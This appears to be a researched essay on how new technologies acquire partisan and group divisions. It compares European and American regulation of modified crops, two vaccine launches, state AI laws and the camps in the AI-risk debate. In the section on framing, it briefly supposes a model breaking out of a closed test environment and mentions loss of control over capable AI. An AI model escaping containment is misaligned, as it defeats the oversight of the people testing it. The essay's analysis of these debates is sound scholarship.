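Their victory was incomplete. By the mid-1990s the industry had organized, and the 1994 WTO agreement on food safety strengthened its case. The EU's 1997 Novel Food Regulation let companies skip a full assessment for a modified food that was substantially equivalent to an existing one. Europe was therefore moving toward the American approach in some respects just before its approvals stopped.

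Skogstad identifies three developments that let campaigners reverse this movement. The first was mad cow disease. The second was the US challenge to Europe's popular ban on hormone-treated beef, a trade dispute that made it easier to present modified food as another American demand. The third was a growing complaint that unelected EU officials had too much power. The Commission's unpopular approvals of modified soybeans and maize gave its critics a good example of that power.

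The two sides eventually compromised on labels. Biotechnology companies accepted that they could not dismiss consumers' worries. Greenpeace gave up its demand for a complete ban, expecting that labels would keep most modified food out of shops. New rules adopted between 2001 and 2003 required a risk assessment for every modified crop and a record of its path from farm to shop, but assigned the assessments to the independent European Food Safety Authority. Skogstad argues that this mixture satisfied neither side.

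Her account explains the content of the European rules better than Bernauer's does. But it also shows that the supporters of caution prevailed when they controlled the right offices and outside events helped them. Their paradigm therefore succeeded partly because of their political strength, which needs its own explanation.

Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, looks for deeper reasons why some descriptions of the technology seemed natural in one country and strange in another. She emphasizes how countries divide responsibility for risk between the state and the market, how their governments use experts, and civic epistemology, her term for citizens' assumptions about when the state's knowledge and reasoning are legitimate.

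In the United States, the government usually leaves risk-taking to private companies and chooses experts mainly for their professional standing. Leading molecular biologists described genetic engineering as precise and predictable, which suited regulating the products rather than the process used to make them. The British state pays for much of the harm from failed innovations through the National Health Service, and its advisers on crops included ecologists, who raised a wider range of uncertainties. Britain chose to regulate the process. German politicians remembered past abuses of science and also worried about an alliance of scientists, industry and the state, so they wanted firm legal limits.

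This helps explain why countries were cautious about some kinds of biotechnology and relaxed about others. British policy was permissive toward embryo research, where a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had won broad trust, but the public rejected modified crops. Americans accepted the crops with little argument but fought for years over cloning and stem cells.

The main difficulty is explaining change over time. If national habits last, they should have made Europe stricter than the United States in the 1970s too, but the opposite was often true. Morag-Levine notes in *The History of Precaution* that both Vogel and his main critics deny that regulatory cultures can explain the present differences. Jasanoff herself rejects the idea that the past rigidly determines later policy. Her account is more useful for explaining how each country interpreted a shock than for predicting when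 rules would change.

### Protectionism and fear of technology

American officials preferred simpler explanations for Europe's resistance. When the United States brought its WTO complaint in 2003, Trade Representative Robert Zoellick said he had waited patiently for European leaders to "deploy reason and science." Others accused Europe of using safety rules to shield its farmers from imports.

Bernauer rejects protectionism as the main cause because processors and retailers, rather than farmers seeking protection, broke up the coalition by abandoning the biotech firms. Processors and retailers were the companies most exposed to campaigners, and they turned toward stricter rules to protect their sales. He also estimates that the EU may have borne most of the total economic cost of the split. American losses were smaller overall, at several hundred million dollars a year, but they fell on biotech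 firms and exporting farmers, who were well organized and had good reason to demand action.

Vogel also does not treat farm protection as a central reason for Europe's stricter rules. He points out that in earlier decades Europeans had complained that American standards, including fuel economy rules and a ban on tuna imports to protect dolphins, were trade barriers. The side with the looser rule often made this accusation, so it is weak evidence of a special European motive.

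The idea that Europeans generally fear technology fits the history even less well. In 1971 Congress refused to pay for a supersonic airliner after environmental groups warned of sonic booms and damage to the atmosphere, while Britain and France kept funding theirs. Vogel sees a close parallel with the later argument over crops. In both cases many people saw new risks and no benefit to themselves, but the skeptical public was American for the airliner and European for crops. Bernauer sees a little truth in claims about national attitudes but considers them close to stereotypes.

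### Whether Europe is more cautious in general

Vogel later claimed more broadly that the United States led in health, safety and environmental regulation from 1960 until around 1990, when Europe took the lead, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). If he is right, the dispute over crops was part of a much larger reversal; otherwise, it needs its own explanation.

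Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, object that Vogel chose prominent cases, which may not be typical. They listed 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random and compared how early and how strictly the United States and Europe regulated them from 1970 to 2004. For about a third of the risks, the two sides were equally cautious throughout. For about a fifth, one side was stricter throughout, and that side was almost as likely to be American as European. The rest showed some change, slightly more often toward greater European caution. Only five of the 100 showed the complete reversal that Vogel describes.

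Their longer case studies also gave mixed results. Europe became stricter on modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change. The United States became stricter on tobacco, fine particles in the air and mad cow disease, including the risk of spreading it through donated blood. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarize this as selective caution on both sides.

Vogel replied that he had meant to study only important risks caused by business. In *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution* (2013), he suggested that the sample would show a clearer shift if it gave more weight to important risks. Adam Burgess, who reviewed both books, agreed that Wiener's team had the stronger evidence but favored Vogel's approach because he saw precaution as part of how Europe defines itself. Wiener and colleagues answered that political identity differs from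 actual policy. They found that about 80 of their 100 risks involved business, and that only 6 percent of those showed the full reversal. They also pointed out that tobacco and fine particles, which are among the deadliest risks in either book, were evidence against Vogel's view.

Wiener's team has the better case that Europe did not become stricter across the board, although its random sample measured official standards, not enforcement. The sample is also less informative about public controversies, since most of the risks in it never caused one. Everyone in this dispute agrees that Europe became stricter on modified food. The team's broader finding makes it more likely that the causes lay in the particular crises, companies and institutions involved with crops.

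### Conditions that can be tested elsewhere

Together, these accounts give five conditions that researchers can look for in other disputes. Bernauer treats distrust of regulators as part of public outrage, but the table lists them separately because people can trust an agency and still dislike a product it approves.

| Condition | EU in the late 1990s | United States in the late 1990s | What to measure |
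|---|---|---|---|
| Public outrage | High in many countries and rising in Britain | Low, with little awareness of the crops | Strong opposition in surveys taken before and after campaigns |
| Trust in regulators | Low after mad cow disease and other scandals | Higher than in Europe | Whether people believe official assurances of safety |
| Industry unity | Retailers and processors broke with biotech firms | Most of the supply chain stayed together | Whether companies lobby on opposite sides |
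| Freedom to act alone | Members could restrict products and help block looser rules | States had little legal room | Whether central law and the courts let local rules stand |
| Access for campaigners | National governments, the Commission and the European Parliament | Few openings at three federal agencies | How many bodies can change or delay a rule |

The AI industry already fails the test of unity, since Anthropic and OpenAI's president are funding opposing campaigns.

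Comparing Europe with the United States cannot show how much each of the five conditions matters, because all five favored restriction in Europe and permissive rules in the United States. Evidence from within each side helps a little. Austrian opinion in 1995 suggests that strong opposition can develop without a scandal as large as mad cow disease. American support for mandatory labels in 1999 suggests that a majority achieves little when campaigners are weak and states have few powers, although awareness of the crops was low, so this support may not have been strong. A state labeling law that survived in court would be a better test, because Bernauer expected its effects to spread through farmers who wanted to keep selling in that state.

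## How a new policy issue acquires party sides

When most new technologies first appear, neither party has a position on them, few voters have thought about them, and legislators have no past votes to defend. Some later become partisan issues, but others, such as genetically modified crops, never divide Democrats from Republicans, even though Europe and the United States disagreed about those crops.

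### Leaders first, voters later

*Issue Evolution*, a 1989 book by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, gives the best-known account of this change, using race as its main case. Until the early 1960s, Republicans in Congress supported civil rights at least as strongly as Democrats, many of whom came from the segregated South. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, and Republicans chose Senator Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it, as their presidential nominee. Over the following years, the parties' members of Congress moved apart on the issue. Voters gradually noticed where each party stood, and their own views came to match their party's. Most new issues never divide voters this way, because party leaders must first take clearly different positions and hold them long enough for voters to notice.

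Voters learn where their side stands from party cues, the signals that leaders give about their party's position. Such cues divided New Zealanders even over whether to change their flag. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters more often adopted the policies of a politician they already supported than switched to one who shared their views.

Carmines has since revised the theory. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) argues that Americans have polarized across whole domains of policy, such as race, and not on one issue at a time. Republicans polarized early and thoroughly on race, while most Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative until recently.

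If they are right, a new issue could skip much of the slow process that Carmines and Stimson described simply by looking like part of a domain that already divides the parties. For example, voters who have never thought about police software may still have firm views about the police.

### Two vaccines

How an issue first reaches the public can affect whether it divides people. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B in the 1990s and all girls aged 11 and 12 against HPV in 2006. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) compares the responses. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements without political controversy, and about 90 percent of children received it. State legislatures rejected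 nearly every proposal to require the HPV vaccine, and by 2013 only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the series.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, blame Merck's decisions for the public dispute over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. Merck first asked regulators for fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to women because only cervical cancer was serious enough to justify the faster review. Newspapers soon carried arguments about a shot that would protect young girls from a sexually transmitted disease.

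Merck then paid for a national campaign to make the vaccine compulsory in schools. It worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. Journalists uncovered the payments, the Texas legislature repealed the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign.

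Public health boards had added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements more quietly, through routine rules, and parents usually heard about it from a pediatrician they had chosen. The HPV vaccine could probably have been introduced the same way, since religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose it if states did not make it compulsory. But with a slower launch, Merck would have lost its lead over a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline.

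Perry's failure is hard to explain with a simple theory of party cues. He was popular with the religious right, so his support should have reassured conservatives. The payments may have discredited him, or his supporters may have cared more about the subject than about his opinion.

*Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan 2010) describes a more direct test of cues, in which participants read arguments about the HPV vaccine from fictional experts whose invented publications suggested particular values. When an expert who seemed to value hierarchy and individualism criticized the vaccine, participants with similar values opposed it more strongly. Egalitarian participants supported it more strongly when an expert who seemed egalitarian defended it. When the researchers swapped the arguments between the experts, the polarization disappeared. The vaccine was the same in both versions, so the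 match between speaker and argument must have made the difference. The experiment could not show how long the effect would last outside a laboratory.

Even so, the two vaccines differed in more than their launch. *On the implications of desexualizing vaccines against sexually transmitted diseases* (Velan and Yadgar, 2017) emphasizes how openly health programs discussed sex. Officials can play down sex by saying little about it or by vaccinating children long before they become sexually active. Giving a baby the hepatitis B vaccine raises few questions about teenage morals, whoever promotes it. A quieter launch might therefore have reduced the conflict over the HPV vaccine without preventing it.

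A policy that starts without controversy can still lose support later. In December 2025 federal advisers voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for babies whose mothers had tested negative, though legal challenges have put the decision on hold. Chatlani (2026), in *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*, reports that the share of newborns who got the shot within a day of birth fell from 79.8 percent in 2022 to 65.6 percent in June 2026. Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, links the decline to vaccine hesitancy and dates its start to mid-2023, more than two years before the vote. Nobody has broken these figures down by party, so the vaccine may have lost support without becoming a partisan issue.

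### Climate change and modified food

Climate change acquired party sides. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the United Nations climate treaty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

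Party leaders had moved apart in the meantime. Al Gore, a Democratic vice president, became the best-known American advocate of action on climate change, and President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions. The order of events fits the theory of issue evolution, although the dates alone cannot prove that voters followed their leaders. Climate policy also involved taxes and controls on energy companies, so it fitted easily into an older dispute over the size of government. Kahan describes positions on climate change as highly charged symbols for large cultural groups. Few childhood vaccines had become such symbols when he wrote.

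Genetically modified food worried Americans in both parties but didn't become such a symbol. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats thought it was worse for health than other food. Federal agencies had settled most questions about the crops under existing laws, so members of Congress rarely had to choose a side in public, and no presidential nominee made the subject a major theme. The crops resembled the hepatitis B vaccine in that respect.

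### Four partisan triggers

AI reached American legislatures with no party owner. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, study what state legislators did with it between 2019 and 2022. They identify four partisan triggers, features of a policy debate that make legislators treat it as a party matter:

1. The definition of the problem. Neither party owned the problem of software whose workings nobody can inspect, but the parties already disagreed about racial discrimination.
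2. The policy tool. Hard governance, meaning binding government regulation, raises old arguments about the size of government. Soft governance, such as notice, disclosure or voluntary standards, raises fewer.
3. The people who take part. A contest between businesses and civil rights groups tends to split legislators by party, while academic witnesses can appeal to both sides.
4. The policy subsystem, which is the established set of actors, institutions and ideas around a policy area such as insurance or criminal justice. A new issue can inherit the quarrels of the area it joins.

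Since AI has uses in almost every policy area, a bill's supporters have some choice about which area to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, and it changes what people think the issue is about. In the more familiar practice of venue shopping, campaigners look for a sympathetic institution, such as a particular court or committee. Europe's early argument over genetically modified crops involved both, because treating the crops as an environmental matter also put environment ministers in charge of the vote.

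The fourth trigger resembles Schmidt and colleagues' argument about domains, but it gives politicians' choices a larger role. If supporters can move a bill from a divided policy area to a less divided one, they may be able to delay or avoid polarization.

### What legislators said

In December 2021 the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Of these, 96 percent wanted AI to be carefully managed. Sixty-five percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. The parties also gave similar support to research funding and to compulsory risk assessments for some products.

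They disagreed more when the questions turned to the role of government or to particular uses of AI.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Favor hard governance of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
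| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The remaining Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans preferred soft governance, while another 8 percent of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies, but on ethical questions both parties ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven groups.

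Only about 43 respondents, a third of the sample, were Democrats, so "67 percent" of Democrats means fewer than thirty legislators. The party gaps on hard governance, policing and weapons are probably too large to be due to chance. The apparent agreements are less certain, because a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference between the parties. The sample also overrepresented Republicans, included no one from California or Texas, and may have overrepresented legislators who were already interested in AI.

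### Four cases from three states

Survey answers cost a legislator nothing, so Jacobson and colleagues also examined votes, hearings and speeches on AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to legislate on AI in pretrial risk assessment, which courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were "free of bias." At a House hearing, supporters warned of racial bias, and one representative denied that it existed. A spokesman for defense lawyers called the problem theoretical and said the existing bail system, which favored people with money, did real harm. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed committee, he dropped the requirement for proof. The final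 version opened documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

Transparency was only part of the reason. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial interest in making the software harder to use. The request for regulation therefore reached Republicans from an established industry. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union also told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. That example shifted the discussion from crime to government use of software and interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

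Illinois passed its first law on AI in hiring the same year. Employers that used AI to analyze video interviews had to notify applicants and get their consent. The bill had support from both parties and no serious resistance from interest groups. During the debate, one Republican called it a good personal protection bill.

In 2021 the Illinois legislature took up an amendment covering employers that relied entirely on AI to decide whom to interview in person. It would require them to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state agency. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the measure as "dipping our toe in the water," since it had no fee, certification or enforcement provision. It passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no. The amendment had brought back the problem of discrimination and also placed a slightly heavier duty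 on businesses, so we cannot tell from this case which of the two changes lost their support.

Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing required insurers to test their use of AI for unfair discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Democrats passed the bill in a party-line vote.

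A year later the same state restricted facial recognition with votes from both parties. The law paused new purchases by police and public schools, set temporary rules and created a group to work on permanent ones. All six academics who gave evidence favored restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The police did not unite against it, and a representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause in purchases. Some legislators who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one.

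Jacobson and colleagues call the facial recognition vote bipartisan in some passages and an example of emerging partisanship in another. Both descriptions have some basis, because Republicans voted on both sides.

### How far the triggers explain the votes

The two Colorado laws only partly fit the theory. The insurance law required insurers to test and report, without enforcement, while the facial recognition law halted purchases by police and schools. The facial recognition law attracted more Republicans, although the insurance law should have attracted more if the policy tool had decided the outcome. The witnesses, the policy area, and whether the law regulated private businesses or the government seem to have mattered more. The two laws differed in all these ways, so comparing them cannot separate the effects.

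Idaho and Illinois provide better evidence on problem definitions because legislators there considered closely related proposals with and without an emphasis on bias. Supporters of the Idaho bill won a unanimous vote, but they did so by dropping both the emphasis on bias and the requirement that had been their original aim. A campaigner who cares mainly about discrimination might reasonably prefer a stronger law passed by one party.

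Legislators who agree on a weak law may also have different plans for what follows. A Democrat can vote for notice and consent as a first step toward stricter rules, and a Republican can do so to make stricter rules seem unnecessary. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, warned that notification might give employers cover to use AI without solving discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues call this agreement a pseudo-consensus and expect it to weaken when legislators propose more demanding rules.

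The cases studied are all enacted laws, so they leave out any bill that party conflict killed, which probably makes early AI policy look more cooperative than it was. The evidence is also old. The votes took place between 2019 and 2022, and the survey ran in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT and before AI developers built large lobbying operations. The party gap in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* may also have narrowed, which suggests that the parties did not move steadily from cooperation to conflict.

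### Absorbed into the old divisions, or across them

Many observers expect AI to become part of the existing dispute between Democrats and Republicans. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI and large technology companies over lost jobs, while Republicans defend the economy's record and point to growth in manual work.

Research on public beliefs gives this view some support. For "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI," published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would lose from AI. The study's preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, reports that a significant part of the public expects AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These people preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help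 workers adapt, and the beliefs already divided voters along party lines. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the researchers sorted people into four groups by their pattern of answers. The most optimistic group expected AI to assist workers and lower prices.

However, people with different beliefs about AI do not always want different policies. In another survey by Magistro and colleagues, of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, people in both parties favored retraining as the answer to job losses from AI, according to Northeastern University. Retraining costs businesses little, so this agreement, too, may not hold if a stricter policy is proposed.

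The political scientist Kyle Saunders thinks that opinion on AI is lining up with existing political divisions among voters but cutting across them among donors, staff and activists. His *AIPolitics 19* replies to the economist Arnold Kling, who expects the activist left to adopt hostility to AI as one more cause. Saunders accepts this for the general public, most of whom care more about inflation or health care than about AI. Among political insiders, though, the technology investor Reid Hoffman and Senator Bernie Sanders are on the same side in elections but far apart on AI, while parts of the labor left and the populist right both dislike it.

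Saunders describes two ways the insiders' division could spread to voters. One is a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI, which could turn more Democrats against it. The other is anger over the electricity and water that data centers use, which has so far been strongest in rural, Republican areas. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed half the city council over a data center. If either happens and voters still have not divided over AI within an election or two, Saunders says, the division never existed outside the political class. Kling expects the 2028 Democratic convention to boo any speaker who praises AI, a prediction that is easier to check.

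Evidence also suggests that arguments about AI do not polarize people by themselves. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted government action by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But people responded more to statements that contradicted their existing beliefs, so the statements brought opinions closer together. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. The researchers suggest that parties have avoided AI partly because it does not mobilize their voters.

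That result may not hold once real party leaders take sides. The researchers presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would connect them with a real politician, which removed the party cue. In the HPV experiment, people's opinions diverged or converged depending on who seemed to be speaking. The two experiments are compatible if people can learn from an argument about AI when they don't know which side it comes from.

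AI questions therefore seem most likely to become partisan when they are part of an existing dispute between the parties, such as policing or business regulation, and party leaders take opposite positions. This seems less likely when a question divides each party's own supporters, as data centers do. Overall support for regulation had not split along party lines by 2026. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that similar shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

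It is also uncertain which party will end up on which side. A 2019 survey that Jacobson and colleagues cite found Democrats more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, the reverse of the pattern after the 2024 election. The parties also reversed positions on race, and voters took much longer to catch up with that change.

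## How arguments about AI risk harden into group positions

Each camp has a better argument than its opponents usually admit. The accelerationist case rests on four premises:

1. AI can speed up medicine, science and production. Each year of delay therefore costs lives and income, even though nobody can name the patients whom an earlier cure would have saved.
2. Early rules protect incumbents. A large company can afford audits and lawyers that would ruin a start-up, and rules based on today's guesses may last long after the guesses prove wrong.
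3. Rivals will not wait. If the United States slows down alone, China takes the lead.
4. Dangers will appear gradually enough for people to correct them.

Governments should therefore let companies deploy AI and deal with harms as they appear.

Supporters hold these premises with varying confidence. Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "everything good is downstream of growth," as Oldenburg and Papyshev report in *The Stories We Govern By*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, is less sure that the technology will turn out well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said his main worry was that society would lock itself into a poor path and bring about the future it wanted to avoid.

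The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise. If people could not correct a serious mistake, competition with China would be a reason to negotiate a joint slowdown. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has defended this premise on a podcast, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his argument. He says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

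The risk-focused case also has four premises:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would be permanent. Nobody could repair human extinction or a lasting loss of control.
2. Developers collect the profits but bear only part of the losses, and a company that slows down alone falls behind.
3. Nobody knows how to guarantee control over a system more capable than its makers.
4. Conclusive proof of danger may arrive only with the dangerous system itself, when it is too late to act on it.

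Developers should therefore have to show that a powerful system is acceptably safe before they release it or, in the strictest version, before they build it.

People inside the industry have endorsed part of this argument. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project (2026) criticizes the letter but agrees with its signers that market competition discourages companies from slowing down. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends the third premise by comparing permanent control to keeping the most complex software ever written completely free of bugs for a century.

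The fourth premise is the easiest to abuse. Taken alone, it would justify restricting almost any new technology, because a lack of evidence of harm would never count as reassurance. So its defenders also need to estimate how likely the harm is.

### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for where such arguments diverge. They used language models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026, and to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind them. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments by different speakers and identified root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. On existential risk, 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions.

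| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The remainder concerned definitions. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. In one pair of interviews, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but considered human interaction preferable.

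LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable. They also disagree about whether experience with past countermeasures applies to a harm that allows no second attempt.

These results come from the guests of one podcast and cover only the reasons people gave in public. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Still, the method may understate conflicts over values. For example, two people can agree that extinction is terrible but disagree about how much economic growth to give up to make it slightly less likely.

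Even if the dispute over AI risk is mainly about causes and forecasts, evidence may not narrow it. *Frame Reflection* (1994), by the policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein, distinguishes disagreements that people can settle by checking facts from policy controversies, which they can't settle that way because the sides use different frames. A frame is a way of describing a problem that implies who is responsible and what should be done. Suppose a model breaks out of a closed test environment. A risk-focused reader may see a system escaping control, while an accelerationist may see a test that caught a fault before release. More detail about the incident might not change either reading.

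Oldenburg and Papyshev found frames of this kind in three manifestos. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt, and another is from Andreessen. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Timnit Gebru's organization, which studies AI's effects on marginalized communities. Each manifesto treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global "off switch," Andreessen expects prosperity only through free markets, and DAIR expects deeper inequality unless affected communities gain power over research.

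Someone who accepts one of these frames has little reason to welcome a modest audit law, which MIRI would consider far too weak and Andreessen would consider an obstacle. But manifestos exist to rally supporters, so comparing one text per group probably exaggerates how far apart the groups' ordinary members are. Oldenburg and Papyshev also did not trace how these ideas reach legislators.

### From disagreement to membership

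Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts may harden into conflicts over identity. This tends to happen when people label their opponents, attack their motives, distrust their evidence, and penalize anyone who concedes a point.

A label ties one opinion to a set of others. If someone calls a supporter of safety audits a "doomer," listeners may assume that she expects extinction and wants all research to stop. In his manifesto, Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" and "communists." He also lists existential risk, tech ethics and social responsibility under the heading "The Enemy," as Arnold and Toner (2024) point out in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. This puts people who disagree sharply with one another into a single hostile group.

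Attacks on motive give listeners a reason to stop weighing an argument. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. One question asked people to choose between helping workers at the expense of tech companies' profits and helping the companies while they eliminated jobs. ITIF calls this a false choice, an objection that seems fair and that readers can check for themselves. The think tank also suggests that the progressive left sees stories about job losses as its best hope of winning elections. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate. Motives do matter when a source has money at stake or controls what the public sees, but questioning them becomes a problem when people do it instead of checking the argument.

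Distrust can then spread from people to evidence. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2024) studied this with 5,566 participants, using the Environmental Protection Agency's defense of spraying citrus crops with antibiotics. Because the agency had defended the practice in similar terms under Presidents Trump and Biden, the researchers could change the administration while keeping the science the same. People trusted the regulation less when the other party's president was in charge. The study was about farming, but government reports on AI safety could meet the same reaction.

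An example with invented numbers shows how distrust keeps people's views apart. One person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 2 percent. Both read a safety report with test results that are five times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Each reader should multiply the odds of danger (the probability that the system is dangerous divided by the probability that it is not) by 5. The first reader moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 5 to 1, which is an 83 percent chance of danger. The second starts at 2 to 98 but distrusts the people who wrote the report and multiplies by only 1.2, which gives a 2.4 percent chance.

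| Reader (invented numbers) | Start | After one report | After five such reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, multiplies by 5 | 50% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| Second reader, multiplies by 1.2 | 2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Second reader with full trust, multiplies by 5 | 2% | 9.3% | 98% |

The gap grows from 48 to 81 percentage points after one report. Most of that growth would have happened even with full trust, because the same evidence raises an estimate of 50 percent by many more points than an estimate of 2 percent. Distrust has a larger effect after five independent reports, when two trusting readers would almost agree but the distrustful reader still considers the danger unlikely.

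That reader may be behaving sensibly, since 1.2 could be the right multiplier if the authors often exaggerate or publish only alarming results. Dan Kahan's work on identity-protective reasoning describes a different cause, which is that people judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. One voter's opinion about AI has almost no effect on whether AI causes a disaster, but the wrong opinion can lose that voter friends or a job. Conforming can therefore be rational for each person even if it harms everyone collectively.

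To test whether skill with numbers makes political bias worse, Kahan and three colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When the same figures described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, those people were the most divided by political outlook. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, so it is weak evidence that skill makes bias worse. It still suggests that better education about AI might not be enough to end the dispute.

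The evidence on whether people are penalized for conceding a point is more limited and comes mainly from participants. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier described SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, as a "litmus test" of where people stood. When a bill serves as such a test, a supporter who admits that a clause is badly written can look disloyal. However, Ball opposed SB 1047, then praised its successor, and remained prominent in AI policy. Such a change may be less risky for people with established reputations than for junior staff.

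### Safety advocates against ethics advocates

Positions have hardened in the same way between two groups that both want more regulation. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study bias, surveillance and the treatment of data workers. They argued that the letter concentrated on speculative dangers and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing.

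*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the complaints each side makes about the other. Ethics advocates describe safety advocates as a narrow group of affluent, highly educated white men who worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. Some ethics advocates also trace the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. Safety advocates answer that their critics rely on insults and dismiss powerful language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what such models could become. Members of both groups say they have suffered professionally for raising their concerns.

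Even the vocabulary causes offense. Calling discrimination a "short-term" problem suggests that people working on it are shortsighted, although discrimination will probably last for decades. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, a wrongful arrest based on faulty software does not count as a safety failure.

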